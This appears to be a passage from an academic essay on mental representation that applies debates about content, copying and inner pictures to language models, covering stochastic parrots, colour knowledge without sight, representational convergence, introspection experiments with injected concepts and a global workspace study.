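Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deliberately deny that basic minds have content. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argue that a scientific account of these minds can appeal to correlations between an animal's states and its surroundings, but that correlation isn't content. They don't think evolution turns correlation into content either, because it can explain why a frog responds to flies but not why the frog's state would present them as flies rather than as food. They conclude that creatures with basic minds, including many animals, respond to things in their surroundings without representing them as being one way or another. Hutto and Myin accept that people who have learned a language do have thoughts with content.

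If they are right, basic minds contain no inner pictures either, because a picture has content. They don't argue from the absence of pictures, though, so they don't make the slip. Their argument also allows that experience makes lasting changes in an animal.

Defenders of teleosemantics reply that a state's history gives it a standard of correctness, so a frog that strikes at a metal pellet has made an error. Hutto and Myin can agree that the strike misfired, just as a heart can fail, and still deny that anything in the frog was false. The question is then what, if anything, content requires beyond a standard of success. Another objection is that Hutto and Myin's account makes the origin of content harder to understand. If language first gave people thoughts with content, the people who developed language must have started without such thoughts, and someone has to explain how their contentless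 exchanges came to mean something.

Tonneau goes further and wants to abandon the idea of internal representation. He argues that people can use one thing to represent another only if they know about the second thing independently. A thermometer can inform people about temperature because they knew about heat and cold before they used thermometers. But if an animal knows its surroundings only through its brain states, it can never use those states in this way. When an inner state that matches the world helps an animal act, Tonneau thinks the match explains the success, and calling the state a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

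Tonneau doesn't make the slip either, since his argument covers states in any format. But he takes his standard from public signs such as maps and thermometers, which people learn to interpret. Slezak criticises theories of representation for failing to distinguish internal from external representations, and a similar complaint applies to Tonneau's argument. A state that works inside an animal may not need a user who knows both the state and the world. Tonneau would ask why anyone should then call it a representation. One possible answer is Ramsey's point about the rat in the maze, on which the rat's inner map is about something and can be wrong, and these two features are much of what philosophers want from content.

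Slezak himself has doubts about error. He compares the meaning of an inner state to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle. The pieces fit together because of their shapes, and the picture is there for our benefit. The comparison is close to Egan's view that content is a gloss on an explanation. It makes a strong point about how a mechanism works from one moment to the next, but it is less convincing about success. The rat could end up at a wall if the maze were different, whereas changing the picture wouldn't stop the pieces from fitting together.

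### Evidence for one meaning as proof of another

The reverse error is to treat evidence for one kind of representation as evidence for another. The standard example is to conclude from the map-like layout of the visual cortex alone that imagery uses the map. Slezak accepts that these maps are pictures, "but only for the theorist".

Observers can also easily infer too much from behaviour. Brooks noted that the robot Herbert seemed to plan paths and build maps, although it did neither. Someone who had only watched it return with a can might have claimed that it stored a map of the building. She could have tested this by opening Herbert's fingers on the way back, which should have made it switch to the rules for setting out.

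People can make the same error about memory. Reciting a poem correctly shows that experience changed the person in a lasting way, but Epstein is right that it doesn't show that her brain contains a copy of the text. When light makes an amnesic mouse freeze, the experiment shows that the mouse stored something, but not whether what it stored could be true or false.

Ramsey finds a similar mistake in claims about artificial neural networks. As Tonneau explains, some researchers say that a network "tacitly" represents categories if it responds differently to members of different categories. Ramsey objects that this only describes a disposition. By the same reasoning, a photocopier would know how to collate pages, and a glass vase would represent the fact that it will break if hit hard enough. A claim about content would need further evidence, such as interventions like those on the Othello network.

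## Disputes about what is inside AI models

Critics often say that language models only repeat text, and defenders reply that the models have learned about the world. The first claim is mostly about stored information and the second about content, so evidence for one may not count against the other.

### Parrots and blurry pictures

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means involving chance) in a 2021 paper on the costs and risks of ever larger language models. They wrote that a model produces text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". On their account, the system has no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of the reader, and readers find meaning in its text because they are used to text written by someone who meant something.

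This argument starts from the training data, which for the models of that time was only text. That is a reason to doubt that the models' states are about anything else. But whether a network contains a model of the world is a question about its internal states, which researchers can examine. The Othello network also learned only from sequences of symbols, yet it formed states that tracked the board and used them to predict moves. So a network that learns only from sequences can represent more than the patterns in them, although the world is far more complex than a board game.

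Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023) reply that a model's words can refer to things. Someone who overhears the name "Annapurna" and takes it for a river has a false belief about a mountain, because her use of the name goes back to people who use it for that mountain. A model gets its names from people too. But this argument only supports the claim that the words in a model's output have content. It isn't evidence that the model's activations do, since a clerk who copies out a letter in a language he can't read also writes words that refer.

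Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) do make a claim about internal states. They think much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. But the same pattern of relations could fit more than one set of things, just as the rat's inner map matched every maze with the same layout.

The premise about training has also become less true. Many current models receive images. Developers also often reward answers that people judge correct, and on Williams's account this can give a model the task of getting facts right. To show that a model represents nothing beyond text, a critic would have to show that it uses even the best candidates for representing the world, such as the states that match the positions of cities, only to keep track of which words go together.

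The writer Ted Chiang made a different comparison in The New Yorker in February 2023, calling ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail. Chiang's essay begins with a photocopier at a German construction company in 2013. The plan of a house gave its three rooms areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save memory, the machine had stored one label and reused it for others that looked similar. Chiang thinks chatbots invent facts in a similar way. He also thinks people take a chatbot's rephrasing as a sign of understanding because they associate word-for-word copying with rote learning.

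Lost detail is evidence about what a model stores, but not about whether its states have content. The measurements of memorisation support Chiang for most of a model's training text, though one model reproduced *Harry Potter* almost in full. The copied plan lost detail and still has content, because it could not be wrong about two of the rooms without being about them. That content comes from the people who drew and read the plan, so the comparison leaves open whether a model's own states have content.

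Chiang pointed out that compression can also require finding a rule. The best way to compress a million sums is to store the rules of arithmetic and work out the answers. He doubted that ChatGPT had learned those rules, because at the time it made mistakes with large numbers. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that did learn such a rule. Its sums started again from 0 at 113, as a clock does at 12, so that 100 + 50 gave 37. They trained it on about 30% of the possible sums, and at first it memorised those and failed on the rest. Much later in training it got the rest right too, and the researchers found that it was adding numbers by combining rotations around a circle.

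### Colour without sight

David Hume wrote in 1748 that a "blind man can form no notion of colours". He thought simple ideas were copies of earlier sensations, so someone who has never seen red has nothing to copy. Bender and Koller similarly claimed in 2020 that a computer system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Hume's argument depends on treating ideas as something like inner pictures. Without that assumption, we have to find out whether someone can acquire mental states about colour in another way.

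Psychologists have tested this by asking blind people to judge from names alone how similar pairs of colours are. In Gloria Marmor's 1978 study, people who had been blind since early life placed the names in roughly the usual colour circle, with orange between red and yellow. Later studies found more variation among blind participants. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper (1992) found that people with red–green colour blindness arranged the names of colours much as other people did, but arranged the colours themselves differently when they saw them.

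Someone can know a thing's colour without using that knowledge. Andrew Connolly and colleagues (2007) found that colour affected how sighted people judged the similarity of fruits and vegetables, but not how blind people did, even those who knew the colours. Judy Kim and colleagues (2021) found that blind and sighted people often disagreed about the colours of particular things but had a similar understanding of how colour works. Both groups thought, for example, that two lemons are more likely to share a colour than two cars.

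Blind people can therefore have thoughts about colour that are right or wrong, presumably without experiencing colour. The vehicles of these thoughts, meaning the brain states that carry their content, may also differ from those in sighted people. Xiaoying Wang and colleagues (2020) found that activity in part of the left temporal lobe reflected knowledge of fruit colours in both blind and sighted people, but activity in a colour-sensitive part of visual cortex did so only in sighted people.

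A similar question arises about language models that have never processed an image. As Williams explains, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared how similar the resulting activations were to each other with how similar the colours are in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate scheme for colour, and found a modest but statistically significant match.

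As with the positions of cities, the match could be a by-product of how people use colour words. Abdou and colleagues' own analysis suggested that the phrases in which these words occur partly explained why some colours matched better than others.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few dozen colour codes, each written as three numbers for red, green and blue, with their names, and asked it to name other codes. To control for memorised associations, they then rotated the whole colour space, so that the codes had new names but similar codes still had similar names. The largest model did much better with these names than with names assigned at random. Patel and Pavlick also tested position words, such as "left", using small grids written as text.

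These results suggest that models can learn relations among colours and positions without sight. They aren't evidence of inner pictures, because coordinates would be enough to store these relations. To show that a state is about colours and not just colour words, researchers need cases in which the relations among colours differ from the relations among the words. For example, English texts often mention black and white together, though few colours look less alike. Researchers could use such pairs to adapt the test that Williams proposed for capital cities.

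### Convergence on reality

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever kind of data they learn from. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. They compare photographs and sentences to different shadows of the same world.

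An image network and a language model have different units, so researchers can't compare their activations number by number. They compare how each network relates its inputs to one another. Suppose two models process a cat, a dog and a car, and produce these activations:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

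A kernel is a function that gives the similarity between two inputs. A simple one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

In both models, this gives 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.6 for dog and car, and 0 for cat and car. Each input has a different vector in each model, but the two kernels are identical, so the models are perfectly aligned.

Real models never match this well, so researchers measure partial agreement in several ways. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities at once, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mutual nearest neighbours compares only which inputs are closest. For example, researchers find the ten inputs nearest to a photograph in one model and the ten nearest to its caption in the other, then calculate the share that match. In Huh and colleagues' comparison of language and image models, this share was higher for better language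 models but reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. They left open whether this counts as strong alignment.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models can seem more alike than they are. The first is the length of their activation vectors. If two models each produced d unrelated random numbers for each of n inputs, their CKA would still be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5 when d is 1,024 and 0.89 when d is 8,192. The nearest-neighbour measure depends much less on vector length. With ten neighbours and the same number of inputs, its chance level would be about 0.01.

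The second reason is the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs to compare, while two 48-layer models give 2,304. With more pairs, the highest score tends to be higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the data so that captions no longer belong to their images. They recalculate the score after each of many shuffles and find a threshold τ that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If s is the original score, the calibrated score is

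max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If a study reports the best pair of layers, the best pair is also chosen after each shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and image models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with size. When similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which they say "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one.

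Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank the criteria for alignment by strength. In their analysis, the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of the strongest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it comes from overlap between neighbours, which is one of the weaker criteria.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object that similarity between models doesn't determine what either model's states are about. Better measurement can't remove this objection. If two cats both had the brain state that switches on for dogs and foxes, the states would match perfectly but could still mean either "dog" or "dog or fox". Landau and Keren think Gröger and colleagues' correction shows that this problem has practical consequences, but the correction only removes similarity due to chance. Two identical copies of a network would still match perfectly after the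 correction, and the content of their states would be just as unclear.

Models can also agree because their training data have the same bias. If people mostly photograph and describe cows in fields, an image network and a language model may both place cows close to grass. Their agreement would then partly reflect what people choose to record. Landau and Keren point out that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

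To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to identify the states that carry the content, show what they do inside each model, and explain how they contribute to its successes and failures. They could, for example, change corresponding states in two models and check whether both then make the same mistake about the world. Kernel alignment isn't evidence of an inner picture either, because the shared structure, like the circle for the days of the week, appears only when someone compares a model's states for many inputs.

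### Reporting an injected concept

If a model says that it is thinking about bread, that is weak evidence of what is happening inside it, because people say such things in its training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested such reports by putting a known state into the model. He concludes that current models have "some functional introspective awareness of their own internal states".

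Lindsey made a vector for "bread" by recording a model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread, then subtracting its average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials he added the vector to its activations while it answered. The model succeeded only if it said that it detected a thought before naming the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

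Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time when vectors were injected at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injected vectors also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. The model can't have worked out the answer by reading its own earlier output. Finally, the report must come from an internal state that represents the first state, not just from a push towards saying a word. If someone stimulates a model to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" without recognising anything. A question about whether the model detects a thought is harder to answer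 this way, because a vector for "bread" has no obvious connection to the word "yes". Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the last condition.

Another experiment tests whether a model uses its earlier states without being asked about them. Lindsey set Opus 4.1's answer to an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. When he injected the vector for that word before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the answer didn't have this effect, so the model's judgement about its intention depended partly on its activations before the word appeared.

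Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to that concept.

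Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. They think a model names the right concept only because the injected vector makes it more likely to talk about that concept. As evidence, they report that correct answers fell sharply when they stopped the injection before the model began its reply.

They also found a tendency to say "yes" to certain questions. At one layer and strength, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and it said "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its detection rate at the same layer, so the tendency doesn't explain the whole effect. But at many other layers, the model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

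Williams and colleagues write that Lederman and Mahowald show that Lindsey's results establish only that the model detects an anomaly. That seems slightly too strong, because Lederman and Mahowald didn't test Claude. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also provides some evidence that models can access content. In its experiment, researchers stop the injection before asking about it, and the model answers with the number of a concept in a list. The list is freshly shuffled, so a tendency to say "bread" wouldn't help the model choose the right number. The average effect was 21.1 percentage points for concept vectors, compared with 0.24 for random vectors of the same size.

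*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has models report the position of an injection, or say that there was none, without naming any concepts. It presents the results of one intervention as evidence against a direct route from the injection to the answer.

Researchers also disagree about how much introspection requires. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes an undemanding definition. For example, it counts a model as introspecting in a minimal sense if the model correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from text it has written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) rejects this because another model could read the same text and draw the same conclusion. Under its definition, an introspective system must be able to learn about its own states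 more reliably than an outsider could using no more computation.

The injection experiments are good evidence that a model's reports can depend on its internal states. They are weaker evidence that the reports accurately describe what those states are about. It is unclear how often either happens in normal use, without injection.

### A workspace for reportable states

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for reportable states that arise without injection. They took the idea of a global workspace from a theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, most processing in the brain is automatic, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a workspace that makes it available for speech, reasoning and other purposes.

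Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a model's activations affect its later output, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Suppose that increasing the activations along some direction by 0.1 typically raises the later score for the word "France" by 0.3. The slope is 3, which suggests that the direction makes the model ready to output "France". Bownds (2026) writes in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens finds concepts that activations are "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of states the J-space.

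According to Anthropic's summary, a model can use one such state for many tasks. Once the state for "France" is active, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still interacted normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

The lens selects states that affect later words, so the model's ability to report them is unsurprising. The flexible use of "France" is better evidence of a workspace, because a state selected by the lens need not help with both capitals and currencies. Blocking the J-space shows that the model needs something in it. This result supports a workspace more strongly if blocking other states with comparable effects on the activations harms reasoning less.

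Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they had several exchanges with Lindsey while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary isn't a wholly independent check.

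The study is about which states a model can use and report. The word "conscious" in Dehaene and Naccache's title raises the further question of whether a model has subjective experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has them.

### States about emotions

When Lindsey injected vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation", Opus 4.1 described emotional responses to them. He notes that the experiment did not test whether anything inside the model corresponded to those claims.

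A state can be about an emotion without being that emotion. For example, a doctor who reads that a patient is terrified thinks about terror without being terrified. The reverse may also be true, since a horse that bolts at a loud noise is frightened but may have no thoughts about fear.

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that responds to frightened characters in stories. This is evidence that the model has a state about fear, like the doctor's thought. If pushing the activations along this direction makes the model write "I'm scared", the doubt about the Golden Gate Bridge example applies here too, because the state's content could be "write as a frightened person would".

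To argue that a state works like fear, the researcher would need evidence that it plays a similar role to fear in animals. For example, the state might arise when something threatens the model's own goals, draw the model's processing towards the threat, and make the model more cautious in tasks that never mention fear. Even this evidence wouldn't show that the model feels anything, and researchers have no agreed test for that.

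### Rewriting "the model represents X"

Suppose an article says, "The language model GPT-Neo represents where cities are." Its evidence is the experiment by Chen and colleagues on the positions of cities. The writer could make the claim precise as follows:

| Part of the claim | What the writer should specify |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The activations for a city's name, along the directions that the probes found |
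| Content | The city's latitude and longitude |
| Meaning intended | Content, not a picture-like layout or a copy of a map stored in the weights |
| Evidence | Probes can predict the coordinates, and disturbing the match makes the model's answers worse |
| What would count against it | Making the activations fit patterns of words instead of true coordinates helps the model more |

The original sentence does not identify a vehicle, because "GPT-Neo" refers to the whole system, and it leaves the content vague. Williams and colleagues note that the term "features" can obscure whether a state stands for a thing, such as Lyon, or a fact, such as Lyon being in France. The probes support only a claim about coordinates.

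Under Baker and colleagues' levels, there is evidence that the activations carry this information and some evidence that the model uses it. But a large enough change to the activations in any direction may damage a model's answers. The evidence that the model uses this information in particular would be stronger if equally large changes in random directions did less harm.

On current evidence, the writer could say: "In GPT-Neo, the activations for a city's name carry information about its latitude and longitude, and disturbing that information makes the model worse at naming the city's country. The experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the activations to represent places or patterns in how people write about them." If a later experiment found that the model did better when its activations fit the true coordinates than when they fit the word patterns, the writer could replace the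 second sentence with that result.
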